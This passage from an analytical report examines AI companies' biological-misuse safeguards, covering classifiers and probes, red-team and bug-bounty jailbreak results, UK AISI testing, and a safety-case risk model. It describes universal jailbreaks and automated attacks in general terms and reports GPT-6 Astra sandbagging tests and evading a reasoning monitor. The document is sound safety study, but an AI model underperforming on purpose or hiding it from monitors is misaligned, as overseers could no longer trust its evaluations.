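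The probe did better than the small classifier from the cascade, and almost as well as the large one, on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks by people. It worked best with the smoothing, the weighting, and activations from all the layers. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers.

### Combining the two scores

In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier, a fine-tuned version of Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision to block depends on both scores:

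final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 3 and the classifier gives it −5. The final score is 1.65 − 2.25 = −0.6. If the threshold for blocking were 0, the user would get the answer, even though the probe's score alone would have blocked it.

Combining the probe's and the classifier's scores helps because one often catches what the other misses. Their scores on the jailbreak attempts agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used to compare the pairs, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they are. This probably matters little for the probe and classifier, since equal weights did almost as well.

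It is less clear whether a probe is harder to fool than a separate classifier. Anthropic claims that an attacker can manipulate a model's final output much more easily than its internal activations. The earlier study cautioned that a probe might be weaker under direct attack, partly because it belongs to the model that the attacker is working on. The attackers in that study did not know about the probes and had no access to them.

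### The tests with human attackers

Anthropic ran its tests through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for people who find security flaws. Testers got eight questions about the four kinds of weapon and tried to find one jailbreak that would make the model answer them all. The largest reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the round.

To grade the answers, the researchers put each question to a model without safeguards. Language models then turned each of its answers into a checklist of important details and counted how many a tester's answer contained. A tester's answer passed if it contained at least half as many of these details as the unguarded model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets passing answers to more than five of the eight questions.

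| System | Compute (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

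Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak. Four attacks on the older design and one on the exchange classifier had produced passing answers to all eight questions.

The top row shows a rebuilt version of the older design, not the system from the 2025 paper, which is why its refusal rate is 0.073% rather than 0.38%. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the drop is only about a third when compared with the rebuilt version. The exchange classifier and the cascade both refused slightly fewer requests than the final system.

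The counts of vulnerabilities are also very small. If the final system were only as strong as the older design, 198,000 attempts would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities, and testers would find one or none about 12% of the time by luck. If it were only as strong as the cascade, they would find one or none about half the time. Even this calculation treats every attempt as independent, although testers often send many small variations of one idea. Testers averaged about 32 seconds per attempt.

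The test conditions also changed between rounds. The four systems did not all guard the same Claude model, and for the last two the researchers replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards. The table is strong evidence that the final system uses much less compute and reasonable evidence that it is no weaker than the others, but poor evidence that it is stronger than the cascade.

### What the tests cannot show

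In the reward programme for the cascade, no single jailbreak got answers to all eight questions that were as detailed as an unguarded model's. But according to a footnote, expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme had therefore missed attacks that a more skilled team could find. This is the best reason for caution, and the paper reports no comparable expert effort against the final system.

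Paid testers differ from real attackers in ways that can make a safeguard look either weaker or stronger than it is. Testers in both the 2025 and 2026 programmes got more help than an attacker would. In the public contest, testers learned immediately from a program whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone trying to build a weapon would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged during that contest, although in normal use it could investigate an account that kept triggering them and fix the weakness. But a reward of $35,000 may not tempt someone who could sell a jailbreak for more or wants to use it, and a government could pay a team to work for months. Estimating risk from hours of testing would require knowing how hard such attackers would try.

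The result also depends on which questions the testers get. In the 2025 reward programme, testers got past the safeguards on the hardest question in only four reports, and on the easiest in more than 30. A different set of ten questions could have made the same prototype look much stronger or weaker. Eight or ten questions also don't cover everything someone would need to know to make a weapon.

Anthropic wrote the rules, chose the questions, built the grader and reported the result. Cunningham and colleagues presented the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference, so other researchers reviewed it, but reviewers do not normally repeat this kind of test. The automatic grading is also imperfect. Sharma and colleagues thought that many answers with fairly high scores were much less useful than an unguarded model's, which would mean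 that the grader overstated the attackers' success.

The 2026 paper also found that two attacks on the older design made the model much less capable, so an attacker who got past the filter would gain less. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. In May 2026, however, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reported an automated attack that reduced the model's ability by less than 5%. It evaded the biology classifier on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful questions, depending on the Claude model. One of the three models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Cunningham and colleagues had used to test their final system. The finding of "no universal jailbreak" was accurate for one contest, but it was a poor guide to what a well-equipped attacker could do a few months later.

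### How many harmless requests it blocks

The 0.05% figure comes from real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Harmful requests are probably much rarer than that, even though one request in 2,000 seems low.

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are real attempts to get help with a weapon, and the classifier catches 90 of those. All three numbers are invented. At a flag rate of 0.05%, the classifier blocks 5,000 requests, of which 4,910 are harmless, or about 55 for each harmful one. If only ten requests a day were harmful and it caught nine, the ratio would be about 555 to one. If 100 were harmful and it still caught 90, but the flag rate were 0.38%, the ratio would be about 421 to one.

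A single flag is therefore weak evidence against a user. In the example with 100 harmful requests, fewer than 2% of the blocked requests are harmful, so a company that banned everyone it flagged would mostly ban innocent people.

The filter also blocks some users more often than others, as happened with Fable 5. If 1% of the 10 million requests concern biology or chemistry, and all the flags fall among them, the filter blocks 5% of those requests. A working chemist could be blocked every day even though the filter blocks only 0.05% of all requests.

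Anthropic has since added a layer that can tolerate many more false alarms because it does not have to block anything. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude gets a short instruction after each answer to assess the conversation for harm and assign it a priority for human review. On Fable 5, this flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. With 10 million harmless conversations a day, that rate would produce 100,000 false flags, far too many to refuse, although reviewers could start with the most serious. The researchers report that the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. The 78% and 94% figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they do not show how much misuse both overlook.

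### What classifiers cost to run

Anthropic estimates that the overhead of the 2026 system would be roughly 1% if it ran on Claude Opus 4's traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. For a company that spends $1 billion a year running its models, the overhead would be about $10 million a year instead of $237 million.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei put the cost of the classifiers higher, at close to 5% of the total cost of running some models. He did not name the models or the version of the classifiers, so both figures may be right.

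Amodei worried that companies, which aren't required to keep their classifiers, would drop them to save money, and that each company that did so would put pressure on the others. A filter that costs 1% considerably weakens that incentive. But companies may also drop a filter to avoid losing customers, such as biologists whose harmless questions keep getting blocked, and a low cost does less to prevent that.

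## OpenAI's biology safeguards from ChatGPT agent to the GPT-6 models

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It could search the web, operate a browser and run code, so a user could give it a whole task instead of a question. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

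OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could give such help. The company's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report for the model, presents the rating as a precaution because earlier models had come close to the threshold and several seemingly minor improvements could together take a model across it. A month before the release, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had said he expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the threshold, according to Fortune (2025).

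Seven biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version of ChatGPT agent that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and others who already had laboratory experience. But it got details wrong in ways that could set someone with some experience back by months.

### What the rating required

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from a model rated High in capability. Staff wrote an internal report on ChatGPT agent's safeguards, and the company's Safety Advisory Group judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI published only a summary because the full report contains details that could help an attacker.

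OpenAI decided what to guard against by working with outside biologists to map how someone might turn a known respiratory virus into a weapon. They identified the steps an attacker could not skip and those where a model would help most. They planned for novices and also for experts working with known threats, although the High threshold concerns only novices. They concluded that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months, which would give OpenAI time to notice.

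OpenAI also sorted biological content into three categories:

- **Weaponisation** is help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as advice on evading the screening of DNA orders.
- **High-risk dual use** is help that meaningfully advances work on a self-replicating organism, even if the purpose is a vaccine.
- **Low-risk dual use** is general explanation that would not enable anyone to do an experiment.

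### From a request to a ban

As the first safeguard, OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all weaponisation requests and to give no detailed, practical help with high-risk dual-use work. A student who asks how scientists weaken a virus for a vaccine should get an explanation but no laboratory plan.

A fast classifier then checks whether the conversation concerns biology. If it does, the system sends the text to a reasoning monitor, a language model that works through the content before assigning the response to one of the three categories. The category determines whether the user may see the response. The filters cover the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

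OpenAI also scans conversations for users who may be trying to create a biological threat. It uses software and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, to decide whom to ban and to look for banned users who return under another account. In extreme cases, the company may notify the police.

### What the recall figures imply

Recall is the share of relevant content that a filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged content that is relevant.

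| Filter | Recall | Precision | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | 0.960 | 0.737 | Text resembling ordinary traffic |
| Reasoning monitor | 0.838 | 0.647 | Borderline cases and jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version |

The monitor checks only what the classifier passes on, so the chance that both work is the product of the two recall figures:

0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.80

On these figures, the two filters together would miss about one dangerous exchange in five. The model's training reduces the number that reach the filters. Without the filters, the agent responded safely to 87.9% of prompts from biologists trying to defeat it. If the filters missed a fifth of the remaining 12.1%, about 2.4% of such prompts would result in a harmful answer reaching the user.

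These calculations are rough, because the two recall figures come from different tests. An attacker who disguises the topic might get past the classifier more than 4% of the time. The monitor probably catches more than 84% of plainly dangerous requests, since OpenAI tested it on hard cases. The multiplication also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but a prompt that gets past the model's training may get past the monitor too. OpenAI concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks, since an attacker would need help over weeks or months.

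About a third of what the monitor flagged in its test was harmless. OpenAI chose to accept more false positives, which burden honest users, to catch more harmful content.

### Testing before the release

Sixteen testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety tried to get dangerous help from an early version of the agent. They sent in 179 sets of conversations, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. For each of these, before release, the company either fixed the weakness or decided on review that its rules allowed the content. It did not publish how many fell into each group.

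The UK AI Security Institute found more serious problems. Over four rounds of testing and repair, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent. It had help that an attacker would lack, including the text of OpenAI's policies and the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI patched all seven attacks and planned to give the institute the updated system for further tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also had early access, but OpenAI published no separate findings from it.

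FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three weaknesses that each let an attacker past some layers of its safeguards, but not all. It judged the agent more resistant to biology jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. But it warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and use of tools, so an attacker who defeated that monitoring might defeat the whole system.

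OpenAI also tested whether the agent, with its safeguards in place, helped novices. People without a background in biosafety took two one-hour written quizzes, one with the agent and one with only search engines and similar resources. On questions about a plant toxin, the average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On questions about anthrax, it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without. The study was too small to detect a modest benefit, so it is evidence only against a large one.

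To test account review, OpenAI put two days of the testers' traffic through its normal process, and staff banned every tester who had been active. But the testers were sending a stream of forbidden requests, and someone who asked one careful question a week would be much harder to notice.

After release, OpenAI continued to search for jailbreaks through a bug bounty. It chose the participants by invitation and application, and asked them to get through a series of steps in biology with a single jailbreak strategy. A response team checks each reported jailbreak, finds out why the safeguards missed it, and updates the filters or recommends retraining the model.

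### Topic first, danger second

OpenAI's first stage checks only whether content is about biology, and its second stage checks whether that content is dangerous. The first stage of Anthropic's newer classifier system is a probe that uses little compute and checks directly for harmful exchanges.

A question's topic is usually easier to recognise than its danger. An attacker who claims to be developing a vaccine may hide the purpose of a question, but the question is still about biology and should reach the monitor. OpenAI can also change what it forbids without retraining the topic classifier.

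The disadvantage is that harmless biology conversations also get the slow check. Suppose 30,000 of a million conversations concern biology. At its published recall and precision, the classifier would catch 28,800 of them and pass on about 39,000 conversations in total, or 3.9% of traffic. Anthropic's probe passed on about 5.5%, so the two designs might use the second stage about equally often in a general chatbot. In a service for biologists, OpenAI's design would send nearly every conversation to the monitor, while a filter for harmful content could let most of them skip it.

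Topic screening therefore suits a general product better than a specialist one. Either design can fail at the first stage, because a coded conversation that does not look like biology never reaches OpenAI's monitor, and a harmful exchange that looks harmless never reaches Anthropic's second classifier.

### How the system covers chemistry

OpenAI gives biology and chemistry a single rating. It tests mainly biology, because biological threats could do more harm, and uses the results as an indicator for both. It still did this for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

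This is a reasonable way to decide when to add safeguards, but it does not show that the safeguards work in chemistry. In the design for ChatGPT agent, the first filter checks for biology and the second uses a list of biological threats. A question about a nerve agent's effects on the body might count as biology, but one about chemical synthesis might not. The model's general training against illicit and violent requests applies to both, but the published recall figures do not measure how well the filters catch chemical weapons requests.

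### From GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra

In August 2025, OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same precautionary rating. The *GPT-5 System Card* introduced "safe-completions", a form of training that replaces the choice between answering and refusing. For a dual-use question, the model should give as much help as is safe, perhaps by explaining a principle without the practical details. GPT-5.2, released in December, kept largely the same safeguards, according to the *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).

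GPT-5.6, released in 2026, added a check on the model's internal activations, similar to Anthropic's probes. According to the AI security company NeuralTrust, in the two larger models of that family, the system pauses the answer if the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, and a separate check decides whether to continue. This could help with a weakness OpenAI had acknowledged in ChatGPT agent, where forbidden information might appear briefly in the agent's visible working before the system blocked the answer. The topic classifier in GPT-5.6 covers cybersecurity as well as biology.

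OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse help with more dual-use subjects when the company has flagged the user as potentially high risk, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A wrongly flagged scientist could therefore lose help that other users still get.

OpenAI reports that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. One test used a fixed set of jailbreaks covering biology, cybersecurity and violence, with the outer filters switched off. This comparison is biased towards Astra, because the jailbreaks came from programs instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. A second test, which is better evidence, used automated attackers that adapted to the model's answers over several exchanges and differed considerably from those used in Astra's training. Astra again did better than its predecessors.

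OpenAI continued to classify Astra as High in biology as a precaution. Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, but two of those tests may have become too easy to be informative. It stayed below the thresholds on all four newer tests for the Critical level. A model reaches that level in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention.

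Stronger refusals also make these tests harder to interpret, because a model that refuses a question may know the answer. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get an upper estimate. On one virology test, this raises Astra's score from 55.8% to 63.1%.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was less resistant to jailbreaks in some tests, and OpenAI responded by adjusting its limits for high-risk requests. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, this only partly solved the problem. OpenAI also strengthened its defences against distillation.

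The model's ability in biology is also uncertain. It scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's tests for High and slightly higher on those for Critical. Among outside testers, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. thezvi suspects the model recognised the tests and did worse on them, which researchers call sandbagging.

OpenAI had already found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform on tests when instructed. On a test of dangerous knowledge, Astra lowered its score from 84.8% to 68.9%. When researchers also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. These results don't show that Astra is inclined to underperform without instructions, and the mixed results for GPT-6.2 may reflect differences between the tests. But they make it less certain that GPT-6.2 belongs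 below Critical. OpenAI kept the High rating and began preparing safeguards for a Critical model in biology.

### Access for life scientists

OpenAI planned from the start to give vetted scientists a less restricted version of ChatGPT agent that would answer dual-use questions in detail but still refuse to help with weapons. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug development whose customers included Amgen and Moderna. OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide in September.

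The latest version, GPT-Rosalind-6, came out on 30 October. It has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra, with no extra training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). It differs from Astra in what it will answer and who may use it. On a set of questions about biological risk, it refused 9.4%, compared with 29.2% for Astra. The previous Rosalind refused 1.8%, so approved scientists may find the new one more restrictive.

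An organisation must show that it has a legitimate mission in the life sciences, a credible use for the model, and proper control over who uses it. OpenAI also verifies companies and other non-government applicants, and has a separate route for government work such as biodefence. Customers must have a qualified person review the model's output before it informs an experiment or publication.

These rules make the organisation partly responsible for preventing misuse. That is sensible for a pharmaceutical company with its own safety staff, but it protects OpenAI less against an authorised employee with bad intentions. Approval covers only a particular field and use, and OpenAI keeps monitoring the account.

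### Whether outsiders can check the safeguards

OpenAI used to argue that its models could not give dangerous help in biology, but with ChatGPT agent it began to argue that safeguards made the model safe. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 essay from the blog AI Lab Watch, describes the same change at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

The essay says that OpenAI and especially Anthropic published decent evidence that their safeguards are robust, but not a complete safety case, meaning a full argument that the risk stays low enough. It says that Google DeepMind published almost nothing about its safeguards and that xAI's claims are dubious. It also objects that, for some companies, outsiders cannot tell whether adequate safeguards run all the time, since a filter gives no protection while it is switched off or in parts of the service it does not cover.

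The essay treats the theft of a model's parameters as a bigger problem than misuse through a company's service. Another critique, *ChatGPT Agent*, calls a claim to have met OpenAI's security standard "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quotes the newsletter Transformer's broader complaint that people are "relying on the good graces of AI companies".

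OpenAI answers that it acted before it had proof of danger, as Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, said in a July article by Fortune (2025). OpenAI can also point to government institutes' tests of its safeguards, and to its own statement that the filters covered all of ChatGPT agent's traffic with a reliability above 99.9%. NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the company's "proactive approach".

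This is a better response to the criticism that OpenAI was careless than to the criticism that nobody can check its safeguards. The institutes tested early versions for a limited time, and the reliability figure is OpenAI's own. An outside auditor with continuing access could confirm that the filters run and that staff act on the alerts, which the published tests cannot confirm.

The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

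## The UK AI Security Institute and the effort needed to defeat a safeguard

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which found the seven universal attacks on early versions of ChatGPT agent, is a government body with about 100 employees. Rishi Sunak's government created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it was renamed in February 2025. By the end of that year it had studied more than 30 advanced AI systems, testing both their abilities and their safeguards.

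### How the institute runs a test

AISI's red team tries to get a company's guarded model to answer questions that the company's policy forbids, then tells the company what worked. The company fixes the weakness and the team tries again. The Indian Express article *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes a session in which four experts asked an unnamed chatbot how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused until they used an automated attack.

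The companies decide what AISI's testers may see. AISI works with Anthropic and OpenAI under voluntary arrangements, and in May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing. OpenAI shared internal material with AISI for ChatGPT agent, and for GPT-5.5 it supplied the forbidden cybersecurity questions, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

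Other evaluators often get less access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limited access, information and time can make outside tests less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to give "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice.

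AISI counts an attack as a universal jailbreak if it works across a range of malicious requests. It also compares the jailbroken model's answers with those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, and reports that its jailbreaks reliably get information that is nearly as accurate. An attack that gets past the filters but leaves the model unable to give useful answers would not meet that standard.

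AISI reports how much expert time an attack took, rather than grading safeguards as pass or fail. Every system it had tested by December 2025 would have failed, so a model that an expert can defeat in ten minutes would get the same grade as one that takes a working day.

Time is also a suitable measure because AISI thinks strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay the point at which dangerous help becomes cheap and common. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare. AISI does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, because building a model with any given ability gets cheaper every year, which makes it harder to ensure that every such model has safeguards.

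### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations, which is a generous reading of two data points. AISI does not name the systems or say that the same company made both. Testers spent the ten minutes on the earlier system finding and applying a weakness that was already public, whereas the later system required a new attack. So part of the difference is that the later system's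 developer had fixed a known weakness. That is a real improvement, but it gives no reason to expect another 40-fold gain from the next model.

AISI also warns that the comparison measures only how often the model complied. It does not show whether the answers were correct or whether a novice could have used them.

Protection varied widely even among recent systems, and basic, widely available jailbreaks defeated some of them. Some models answered some forbidden requests without any jailbreak. Protection also varied by subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, said that defeating safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

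More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public contest, a model's score on a science test accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into defences. This means a company can make its model more robust by doing that work, but could also release a very capable model with weak safeguards.

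### Results from 2026

The institute's public results on the newest models mostly concern cybersecurity, so they do not add to the biology figures. In spring 2026 it found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the attack took six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

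GPT-5.6 followed in July. The security company Penligent, summarising OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch. AISI's team developed some of them within hours, although it had extensive inside information. AISI had less success with Claude Fable 5 in June.

These results show that a few hours of expert work could still defeat the cybersecurity safeguards on some of the best-defended models. None of them is a clean measure of progress since 2025, because the subject is different, the testers had different amounts of help, and the companies were changing the safeguards between rounds.

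### The American centre

The institute's American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now called CAISSI. The two bodies jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the open-weight model Kimi K3, which covered its cybersecurity abilities but not its safeguards.

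The American centre has published less about how long safeguards last under attack. Its main contribution to method is NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance issued for a second round of public comment. The companies reported the centre's work on ChatGPT agent and Fable 5 in only a sentence or two.

Funding may explain some of the difference. The Indian Express puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $10 million. The British institute has £360 million in government funding, spread over more than one year. Britain also set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in 2026 with £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times.

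### Principles for judging a safeguard

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, recommends five steps for deciding whether a model is safe to release. A company cannot determine this from a time such as seven hours.

The developer first states what its safeguards must achieve. If its usage policy forbids people from planning cyberattacks with the model, for example, AISI wants the developer to turn this into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such planning. AISI also wants the developer to name the kinds of attacker it has in mind and any assumptions it makes.

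Next, the developer describes its safeguards. AISI distinguishes system safeguards, such as a classifier that blocks an answer, from access safeguards, which keep an attacker off the service. It also includes maintenance safeguards, such as a process for finding and fixing jailbreaks, to keep the others effective as new attacks appear. The principles do not cover theft of the model's parameters.

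In the third step, the developer gathers evidence from red-teaming, fixed sets of test questions or automated attacks. Outsiders should either collect some of this evidence or review the developer's. In the fourth step, the developer plans regular reassessments, since a safeguard that was adequate at launch may not remain adequate. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement. AISI suggests sharing this reasoning with outside reviewers and possibly publishing a version with the sensitive parts removed.

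Stating the requirement first makes gaps in the evidence easier to see. For example, if Anthropic had published a requirement for biology with Fable 5, readers would have seen at once that none of its published attack results addressed it.

The principles do not set a sufficient level of protection, such as a number of hours, so the hardest judgement is left to the developer. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, argues that there is still no agreed way to make that judgement. It recommends that companies report results on shared tests, including how easily an attacker can bypass the safeguards and what the model can do afterwards. It also recommends separate reports for each major version of a service, since one model may have different safeguards for different customers.

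### An example safety case

In May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which discusses what a developer should measure and what result would be good enough for a given level of risk. It introduces *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which gives a worked answer. Three of that paper's six authors work at the institute.

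Clymer and colleagues' safety case concerns an imaginary company whose model, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they count only attempts on which someone spends more than two weeks.

Experts on the threat first write a set of requests that a malicious user would need to make. Red-teamers try to get useful answers to them from the guarded model, and the company records how many answers each tester has after each hour of work. It scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model gives. The result is a curve showing how long it takes to get forbidden answers.

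The company measures bans separately, because a tester who keeps losing accounts spends less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, it tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second team works out how long the penalty should be by trying to get past the identity checks and back onto the service. Experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team cannot try.

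The next step converts time into risk. For any version of the model, the expected damage in a year is

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who has spent time *t* succeeds. The integral averages that chance over everyone who tries.

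Safeguards enter the formula by slowing people down. Suppose someone can put *Q* useful requests a day to an unguarded model. They need *r*/*Q* days to get *r* answers. If evading the safeguards for those answers takes another *E*(*r*) days, then

*p*′(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(*r*/*Q*)

where *p* is the chance of success with the unguarded model and *p*′ is the chance with the guarded one. In words, the attacker gets just as far but arrives later, and some people will have given up by then. The company calculates the risk with the guarded model, subtracts the risk if the model did not exist, and compares the difference with its threshold.

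### The calculation with small numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Ten people a year attempt some serious harm. Five give up after 30 days and five after 90 days. Without the model, each person in the first group has a 0.5% chance of success and each person in the second has a 1.5% chance, so the expected number of successes is 5 × 0.005 + 5 × 0.015 = 0.10 a year.

An unguarded model gives each of them one useful answer a day. Thirty answers raise the chance of success to 2%, 90 raise it to 6%, and other numbers raise it in proportion. The expected number of successes is now 0.40 a year, so the model adds 0.30. The company has decided to accept no more than 0.10 extra successes a year, or one every ten years.

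| Situation | Answers in 30 days | Answers in 90 days | Successes a year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Unguarded model | 30 | 90 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Every answer takes two extra days | 10 | 30 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Universal jailbreak after three days, no bans | 27 | 87 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Same jailbreak, ban after 20 answers, ten days to return | 20 | 60 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
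| Same jailbreak, ban after 5 answers, ten days to return | 10 | 30 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Same jailbreak, ban after 5 answers, one day to return | 23 | 73 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

The safeguards keep the company well below its threshold if attackers must spend effort on every answer. A universal jailbreak removes nearly all of that protection, because the attacker spends the effort once and then gets answers at the normal rate. Banning the account after five answers restores the protection, but only if the attacker needs a long time to return. The company exceeds its threshold if it notices the attacker only after 20 answers, or if the attacker can get a new account in a day.

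If the attackers in this example were as skilled as AISI's experts, raising the time to find a universal jailbreak from ten minutes to seven hours, as in AISI's figures, would reduce the added risk by less than 0.01. Making jailbreaks harder to find helps mostly because some people never find one and because the company has more time to notice those who are trying.

The table can overstate how much bans slow an attacker, because its figures treat a banned attacker as idle, while a real one could carry on with other parts of the project.

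### What happens after release

Clymer and colleagues require the imaginary company to keep testing after release, because many more people will then be looking for weaknesses. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the company has a month to improve its safeguards or restrict access to the model.

To check whether a month is quick enough, they simulate a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing and making the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk crosses the threshold three months later, because people partway through an attempt speed up but still need time to finish. A month would be far too long for harm that someone could cause in a few days, and the researchers leave that problem open.

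The imaginary company may also be more diligent than most real ones. It updates the model and its classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks, and it buys jailbreaks on the black market when the price falls to what a novice might pay.

### Where the argument is weakest

The safety case depends on testers who are at least as good as the attackers. They also have some advantages over attackers. They get immediate feedback on each answer, like the testers in Anthropic's public contest, and Clymer and colleagues let them start with the easiest questions, while an attacker would need answers to particular questions. These advantages make the safeguards look weaker than they are, and a safety case should err in that direction.

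An outside team may have days or weeks to test a model before launch, while attackers can try for as long as the model is available. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, AISI acknowledged this in an early report on an Anthropic model, saying it expected real users to find more ways past the safeguards than its own staff had found with limited time and resources. Paid testers can also lose interest, so the safety case includes paying them bonuses and dropping those who do much worse than the others.

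More seriously, the case covers only novices. Even a perfectly made case would not address the expert teams that worry Anthropic most. Adapting the case to them would require estimating how many such teams might try and how long they would persist, and nobody has good data on either.

The numbers for novices are not much more certain. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They propose cautious values but recognise that a model built entirely from worst cases would raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly. The calculation may be more useful for showing which inputs matter than for its final figure. In the example above, a company would learn more from measuring how quickly it bans people than from spending another week looking for jailbreaks.

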